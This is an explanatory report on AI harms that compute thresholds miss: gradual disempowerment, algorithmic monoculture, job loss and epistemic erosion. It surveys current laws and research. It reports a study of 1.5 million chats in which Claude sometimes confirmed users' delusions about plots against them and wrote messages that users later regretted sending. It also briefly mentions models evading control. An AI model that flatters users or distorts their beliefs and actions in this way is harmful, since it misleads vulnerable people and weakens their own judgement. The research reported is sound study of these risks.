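# Structural and diffuse AI risks that training-compute rules cannot address

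## What do training-compute rules regulate, and which risks do they leave out?

Compute governance means using control over chips, data centres and cloud services to pursue policy aims for artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known legal tool is the compute threshold, which places legal duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing to build a model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted one since 2024.

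Legislators wrote these rules mainly with sudden and severe harms in mind, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A rule that catches a dangerous new model may do nothing about harms that build up slowly and whose size depends on how many people and organisations use AI. People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence (gradual disempowerment). Many institutions could rely on the same models and so repeat the same errors (algorithmic monoculture). Workers could lose jobs to AI. A society that relies heavily on AI could also get worse at producing and checking knowledge (epistemic erosion).

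### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer's computers pass huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Each time someone uses the trained model, a computer runs their input through the parameters to produce an output, a process called inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average a little less than one English word. A long answer has more tokens than a short one, so it takes more inference.

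Engineers measure the computation used in training and inference in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American rules, would take roughly 10,000 of these chips running at full rated speed for a year.

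A model's training compute is fixed by the time it goes on sale, but its inference compute keeps growing for as long as people use it. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and its cumulative inference compute can then exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

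### How a threshold works, and which ones are in force

Training-compute rules impose duties on a developer when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold. Regulators chose this measure because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's error falls fairly regularly as training compute rises. Heim and Koessler also list practical advantages. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, the rule also doesn't apply to small firms.

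The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and could pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act provides for updates to the threshold as technology changes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, since better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability.

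In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Companies training models above it had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. The order also required anyone who possessed a large computing cluster to report it, whether they used it to train models or to run them. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, and states have since replaced some of its requirements with their own.

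California's SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models exceeded it as of October that year. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, a state department must report each year on whether the law's thresholds still make sense. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

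New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, bringing it close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they don't, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

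Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law for models that combine massive training compute with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). All three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

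New York's frontier AI law applies to a narrow group of companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models fall outside the definition of a frontier developer. A bank could use another developer's frontier model to make every lending decision and have no duties under this law.

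The other clause defines "catastrophic risk". The harm must be death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or over $1 billion in property damage, and it must arise from "a single incident". In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A hundred thousand unfair job rejections spread over a thousand employers would not qualify, because they are not a single incident.

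### Three things compute policy can do

Thresholds are one use of compute among several. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing hardware suits regulators better than data or algorithms do. Large clusters are hard to hide, a government can physically deny someone a chip, computing power is easy to count, and a handful of companies dominate key steps of the supply chain. From these properties they derive three capacities:

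- **Visibility** is the ability to track and assess how people develop and use advanced AI. Their examples include reports from cloud companies on large training runs and an international registry of chips.
- **Allocation** is influence over which systems get built, when and by whom. A government might steer computing power towards beneficial projects, spread it across countries, or change the overall pace of progress.
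- **Enforcement** is the ability to make developers comply. Chipmakers could limit how many chips can be networked together, for instance, or several parties could hold joint control over a risky training run.

Current laws mostly give regulators visibility, and mostly into training. Sastry and colleagues define visibility more broadly, to include *use*, which leaves room for measures that govern inference, such as usage reports or a legal cap on the compute that runs models. They also write that compute is only part of AI governance, and they advise reserving compute controls for risks that justify acting before any harm has happened. It is far from clear that slow, diffuse harms meet that condition.

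### Structural risk and a test for it

The idea of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that these categories cover only the last step before the harm, and so only a single culprit or faulty machine. Technology can also do damage by changing the incentives that everyone faces. They cite one reading of the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as intended and no one misused them.

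Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk, and this claim sets the structural view apart. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than which skier set it off. One of their examples is labour displacement. If AI makes it cheaper to replace workers with machines, each firm that does so is responding sensibly to its costs, and restraint by one firm changes little.

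Structural risks can be hard to separate from accidents. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the crash looked like a machine-vision failure, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that engineers had switched off the emergency brake under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Many ordinary accidents also have structural causes, and a later commentary, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warns that a separate class of "structural risks" would have vague boundaries.

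A narrower test is enough for judging compute rules, namely whether the harm changes when the model stays the same and only how widely people use it varies.

- **Bioweapons:** one malicious user with one copy can do the damage, so wider use raises the odds that such a person has access but is not what makes the harm possible.
- **Gradual disempowerment:** if one firm or ministry hands its decisions to the model, citizens keep their leverage, and if nearly all of them do, citizens may not.
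- **Algorithmic monoculture:** a hiring model that misjudges a certain kind of applicant costs that person one job when one employer uses it, and every job when they all do.
- **Labour displacement:** the number of workers affected rises with the amount of work that employers give to the model.
- **Epistemic erosion:** a few people who stop checking facts for themselves can rely on everyone else's checking, which no longer works once most people have stopped.

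Training compute stays the same in each of these comparisons, so a rule based only on training compute will treat the two cases alike.

Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models will probably attract more users and heavier reliance, so training compute also partly indicates how much is at stake if a model fails. This is plausible when comparing a frontier model with a student project. It helps much less after release, when a model's use can grow a hundredfold without any additional training, and it doesn't help with an inexpensive model below the compute threshold that is built into thousands of products. Heim and Koessler seem to accept this, since they suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. The EU's AI Act already lists a model's reach among the grounds for classifying it as a systemic risk.

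### Why testing before release misses these harms

A threshold usually leads to an evaluation, but *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the evaluation will not find the risks that the threshold misses. The paper examines "model-level governance", meaning rules and safeguards that depend on what a given model can do. It defines diffusion effects as the aggregate effects of widespread deployment of AI systems and of interactions between them. Diffusion can produce a "collective capability", which nobody can predict by studying the model. The paper gives monoculture as an example, where one or a few models dominate and a subtle flaw turns up everywhere. Another example is cascading failure, where AI agents acting in linked systems such as financial markets set off one another's errors.

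Tests run before release lack the information needed to judge some risks. Suppose a laboratory finds that a model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good loan applicants, which may be better than a human loan officer does. Whether this becomes a social problem depends on how many lenders adopt the model and whether rejected applicants can go elsewhere, and neither is settled when the model is tested. Goemans and colleagues note that testing one model in isolation also fails to reveal miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents.

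More testing of the same kind would not close the gap, and forecasting offers little help for now. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting promising for gains from extra inference compute, where regular scaling patterns are emerging, but they think even "nowcasting" diffusion effects, or estimating their present state, is difficult. They recommend involving social scientists, economists and platform companies, and complementing model-level rules with rules for organisations and for the conduct of AI agents.

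This position paper does not measure how large diffusion effects are, and most of its authors work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in where legal duties fall. The argument about missing information holds despite these limitations.

### The case for thresholds as a filter

Critics also doubt that compute thresholds work for the risks they are meant to address. The AI developer Cohere argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that compute is a poor guide to capability, because better data and fine-tuning let small models beat much larger ones. It also argued that capability is a poor guide to risk, which depends on where and how people deploy a model. Erben and colleagues, who favour thresholds, agree that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several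 prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Defenders reply that a threshold need not measure risk precisely. Heim and Koessler describe it as an "initial filter" that regulators can use to pick out models for closer examination, before deciding what safeguards each model needs. They add that most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends thresholds as a filter, on grounds of cost. It argues that they exist to catch "anticipated" risks, from abilities that models lack today but may soon acquire, and that those abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. The article concedes that thresholds are poorly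 suited to other problems, such as non-consensual sexual imagery or racial bias.

This is a good answer to the charge of crudeness, since a crude filter is acceptable if a better test follows it. But testing for dangerous capabilities doesn't detect the four risks here. A model could pass every such evaluation and still end up making the decisions in every hiring department in the country.

The defenders' other main argument is about timing. Heim and Koessler reject the number of users as a first filter because nobody knows it until after release, which is too late when a single release can do the damage. For harms that accumulate over years of use, a regulator can wait for the usage figures, provided that society has not by then become too dependent on the model to stop using it.

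## How could people lose influence without any single dangerous model?

Employers, governments and the media depend on people, which gives people influence over them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could gradually weaken that influence until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under. In their account, this could happen without any AI system seeking power, escaping its developers or helping a terrorist, even if every model passed its safety tests and did exactly what its user asked.

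### The argument step by step

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law of its own accord. Newspapers and film studios need people to make things and other people to pay attention.
2. AI can take over more and more of these roles, including the ones in which people make decisions.
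3. Competition rewards whoever makes the switch. A firm that keeps its human staff out of loyalty has higher costs than its rivals, and an army that waits for human judgment is slower than one that doesn't.
4. An institution that needs people less has less reason to look after them.
5. Losses in the economy, in culture and in the state reinforce one another, so people can't easily use their power in one to repair the damage in another.

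The word "partly" in the first step matters because governments also look after citizens out of law, habit and conviction. The worry is that these motives have long coincided with governments' material interests, and nobody knows how well they would protect citizens on their own.

The fifth step makes the drift hard to reverse. People whose wages fall can normally vote for redistribution, and people whose government ignores them can strike or turn to the press. But the companies that profit from replacing workers will have more money for lobbying and shaping public opinion, and they will use it to defend the change. This puts politics and culture under pressure just when workers need them.

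### When a state's revenue moves from wages to AI profits

In a hypothetical example, a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. AI then grows the economy by 50 per cent but halves total wages.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,200 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 240 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 330 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 27% |

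Suppose ministers consider a rule that would raise wages by 10 per cent and cut profits by 10 per cent, such as a duty to keep human staff in certain jobs. Before AI, the rule brings in 18 more in wage tax and loses 8 in profits tax, so the treasury gains 10. After AI, it brings in 9 more in wage tax and loses 24 in profits tax, so the treasury loses 15. Even if the same ministers are in office with the same sympathies, protecting workers now reduces the money available for hospitals instead of increasing it.

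If a government relies on a few large companies for tax revenue instead of on workers, those companies can threaten to move their data centres abroad. Schooling earns the treasury less, because fewer pupils will ever pay much tax, and a general strike costs it less. If AI also does much of the work of police and officials, ministers need less public cooperation to carry out unpopular decisions.

Political scientists have long debated a similar pattern in rentier states, which live off oil or gas revenue. Some argue that these states are less accountable to their citizens because they hardly tax them. The usual counterexample is Norway, which was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one.

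In the invented country, raising the profits tax from 20 to 45 per cent would bring in another 300, exactly enough to replace the wages workers lost. Whether a government would do this depends on how much pressure citizens can still apply. If it did, they would be living on payments that a later government could cut.

### A slow build-up that ends in collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also argues that an AI catastrophe need not come from one extremely powerful system, but in her account the gradual harm ends in a crash. She contrasts "decisive" risk, where a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, where smaller harms wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares the accumulative process to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

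Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

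Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which institutions could go on working, perhaps more efficiently than now, while people's wishes count for less and less. This process does not depend on a blackout or other triggering event that compute rules could prevent. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, by contrast, testing frontier models for cyberattack skills might prevent the event that sets off the collapse, although some other shock could still hit a weakened society.

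Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse would spread, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She accepts that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and she says the hypothesis still needs to be validated through simulations.

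### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat the public as passive. The feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks AI's opponents may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers were, because AI threatens highly skilled professionals.

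Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, so a uniform worldwide slide looks unlikely. The European Union's tradition of worker protection and social insurance may soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Within countries, people who depend on the AI industry for their living could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by those who have lost work or autonomy.

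The paper's main new idea is the "social singularity", a point at which the expectation of superhuman AI alone disrupts society enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before any such system exists. A forecast of disempowerment might then alarm people into preventing it.

Jedlička slightly overstates what the gradual accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution, as Jedlička notes, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. The historical cases are also largely inconclusive, since Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that suppressed uprisings can strengthen the order they attack.

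Defenders of the gradual argument can accept most of this critique and reply that the outcome depends on timing. A strike works when the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters won limits on AI while studios still couldn't make television without them, but the same strike might achieve little ten years later. National differences may not last if countries that restrain AI fall behind those that don't. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, so the remaining disagreement is about whether serious opposition will form before people lose the means to make it effective.

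There are signs that support for handing authority to AI is forming. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November, citing unnamed sources, that some employees of the AI developer Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Executives at Meta and OpenAI had already spoken publicly against such a handover. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

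This distinction answers the charge that Amodei wants AI to rule, but not the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who think people would lose influence because AI completes one task after another, without anyone choosing to be governed by it. Amodei also accused rivals of adopting the language of human control without changing much about what they build. If that is right, the companies disagree in public while competition pushes them all in the same direction. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He says in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

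### Good advice, votes and laws

People who are slowly losing influence would have very capable AI advisers. If those advisers are aligned, meaning they faithfully serve their users' interests, they should warn their users and help them resist. On this view, gradual disempowerment could happen only if alignment had failed.

Good advice to each person can still produce a bad result for everyone. An honest assistant would tell a factory owner that replacing staff is the way to stay in business, and tell the staff that they have little left to bargain with. Both would be better informed, but the workers would still lose their jobs. The objection is stronger if AI helps people act together, for example by negotiating an agreement among thousands of firms that none could arrange alone. Kulveit and colleagues see some promise in this, and their proposals include AI delegates that speak for people.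 But someone has to set up such arrangements while the parties still have something to offer one another.

The objection that voters and the law can correct the drift is harder to answer. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments compete for their support and spend heavily on them. A majority without work could still tax AI profits, guarantee everyone an income and reserve certain decisions for humans.

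One reply is that today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their position is a poor guide to a country where nearly everyone depends on transfers. Another is that laws need people to carry them out. Governments that wanted to ignore an election or a court have had to worry that soldiers and officials would refuse, and automation could remove that worry. These replies suggest that voters could correct the problem fairly easily at the start but would find it harder the longer they waited, though neither shows that democracies will fail to act.

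The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether societies are organised around human flourishing even now, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. If so, AI would be speeding up an old process, and fixing AI alone wouldn't stop it.

Others question whether losing relative power is bad. Europe's aristocrats lost much of theirs during industrialisation, yet many still lived well and few people now regret the change. But the aristocrats' power passed to other people, under laws that still protected the aristocrats too. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an absolute form of disempowerment, in which people could no longer count on meeting their basic needs, and the comparison gives little reason to worry less about that.

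### What 1.5 million conversations show

Most of this debate concerns the future. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in the present, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

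The study looks at individuals and counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't really hold that view, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

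A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In moderate and severe cases, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user's regret at sending a message the assistant had written.

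| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions and actions across different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

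These rates are low, but AI assistants have many users, and 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be about 76,000. The rates also vary a lot by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

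The researchers also had Opus rate four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability. Distortion was generally more common when these conditions were more severe. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

In the worst cases, Claude told users they were right about elaborate plots against them. Some of these users then ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most kept believing in the plots. Others sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

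The precise figures are somewhat uncertain. On a test set, over 95 per cent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as agreement. Such errors could noticeably change a rate as small as 0.076 per cent. The signs of actual harm probably understate the problem, since many people who regret taking advice never return to the same chat to mention it.

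To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before, but the increase took several months and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, so the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it, because the rate also rose within the high-risk topics.

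An assistant trained to please its users may not tell them that they rely on it too much, which would weaken the hope for aligned advisers. In the same ratings, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell well below average once users had visibly acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed. The researchers then tested a preference model, which scores answers during training so that an assistant learns what people like. They used one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering replies, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often such replies appeared.

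None of this measures the power of institutions. The researchers didn't follow users from one chat to the next, and their sample included only consumer chats, so it wouldn't show a bank or a ministry replacing its staff with AI. More basically, a worker could understand the world perfectly, act on their own values and still have no bargaining power. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the distortions they measured.

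Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If members of these teams let the AI decide what matters, economic and cultural work could drift away from human values even if a person is still nominally in charge. This is plausible, but testing it would take evidence from workplaces and public offices, which might include who can overrule an AI recommendation and how often anyone does.

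### Proposed remedies, and where compute comes in

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers and governments to track how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and keep them involved. They also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and research on keeping whole societies in line with human interests, since aligning each model would not be enough. These measures act on institutions rather than on chips or training runs.

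Sharma and colleagues suggest two changes to the design of assistants, neither of which involves compute. Developers could train assistants on how users fare in the long run instead of on instant approval, and assistants could check in with users from time to time about how the relationship is going. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and then to people who can't afford basic needs. It concludes that much of this risk has to be managed downstream, by guiding how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

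Compute has a clearer place in Kasirzadeh's plan, which has two tiers. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. For decisive risks, she proposes central oversight of advanced AI development, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. Compute thresholds and chip registries would fit into the central tier, but that tier is meant for sudden catastrophes. The sector bodies would need to know what AI is doing in hospitals, markets and elections, which records of training runs don't show.

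OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that keeping people in control is a reason to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Regulators could try to enforce such a limit through training compute, and it might slow the second step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which AI takes over more human roles. But models below the limit could keep spreading, and employers could still use them to replace people.

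## What happens when everyone relies on the same few models?

A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer has long had a chance with the next, because employers make different mistakes. One manager might reject a good application because of a gap in the work history, and another might not care. Algorithmic monoculture, in which employers share one model or use different models that make the same mistakes, takes away that second chance. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field in a region if they are all planted with the same crop.

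Hiring is the usual example because many large employers already share vendors. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, cite a figure of 700 companies, including over 30 per cent of the Fortune 100, using HireVue's screening tools. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who discovered that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and lowered his score because of it.

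### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. Greater accuracy, the obvious argument for sharing an algorithm, may therefore not be enough to justify it.

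In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the human evaluators make mistakes independently. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

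Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to an employer. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 59 per cent of the time. A firm can then expect to hire someone of this value:

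| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $124,100 | $123,000 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,200 | $123,300 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it. Each then expects $123,300, less than the $124,100 each would have expected if neither had bought it.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. It has to take the next name on the same list its rival used, with the same mistakes. If the algorithm has wrongly ranked the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas an independent second evaluator might not.

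Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under the Mallows model, there is always an algorithm that each firm has reason to buy but that leaves both worse off, however good their evaluators are. Their argument starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well using it or keeping its own evaluator. A firm with an evaluator would do better if its rival also had one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain if both went back to evaluators. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it, but both still do worse than if both used evaluators.

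The trap arises only under fairly narrow conditions, though, and the losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. With three candidates and a different kind of noise, welfare falls by about 4 per cent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much more accurate algorithm raises welfare even when everyone uses it, and under another common ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

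Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses selfishly, total welfare is at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and sources of advice. They call this reassuring, though losing half would still be a large loss. The guarantee assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. It weakens as advice becomes systematically biased against some candidates, and with extreme bias the loss has no limit.

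### Measuring who gets shut out

Both of these papers count only the value that employers receive. An applicant cares about something else, namely whether anyone will say yes. Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of this, which they call outcome homogenization. It is the share of people whom every decision-maker fails, divided by the share one would expect if the errors were independent:

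outcome homogenization = observed rate of failure by everyone ÷ product of the individual failure rates

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same qualified person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If they share one model, they all reject the same people, so the chance is 20 per cent, which is 25 times as high. Among 10,000 qualified applicants, all three employers would reject 2,000 people instead of 80.

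Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing any one employer would reveal no difference. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that most research on hiring algorithms takes the employer's perspective, examining whether the tool saves money or complies with discrimination law. This research therefore misses how a shared vendor links one applicant's results across many employers.

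The ratio can be high even when few people are harmed. A shared model that wrongly rejects only 2 per cent of applicants has a ratio of 2,500, a hundred times higher than in the example above, although it shuts out a tenth as many people. Bommasani and colleagues chose a relative measure so that high accuracy would not hide the people whom every system fails. But readers also need the observed rate to judge how serious the problem is.

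Human decisions can also produce a ratio above 1 because managers share prejudices, but some managers are more prejudiced than others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites evidence that American employers were 2.1 per cent less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, with large differences between employers. An applicant who meets a biased employer can therefore try a fairer one, which would be impossible if all employers adopted models with the same bias.

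### The first tests gave mixed results

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people more often. They first studied shared training data, using records of 1,000 German credit contracts and US census data on 3.6 million people. For each dataset, they trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same size.

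The models' error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, yet sharing a sample generally increased the number of people whom every model failed. There were exceptions, partly because such failures are rare, which makes the counts noisy. In the census data, homogenization was clearly greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness audit that compares only group averages could miss most of this homogenization.

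Sharing a model had less predictable effects. The researchers adapted CLIP, a large image model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Systems built on CLIP failed on the same people less often than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They guess that the systems trained from scratch had all picked up the oddities of one small set of photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

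How developers adapted the shared model also mattered. With both CLIP and a language model called RoBERTa, outcomes were more alike when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. This is relevant today because many companies use a large model through a paid service and change little beyond the instructions. But spotting necklaces is very different from deciding who gets a loan, and these models are tiny by today's standards.

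### Do rival models make different mistakes?

An employer that buys from a different AI company than its competitors do may not avoid monoculture, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set, usually with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

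Models from the same company were more alike. Surprisingly, accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies. Compute thresholds single out the most capable models, whose mistakes overlap most, but the tests that follow usually examine each model alone.

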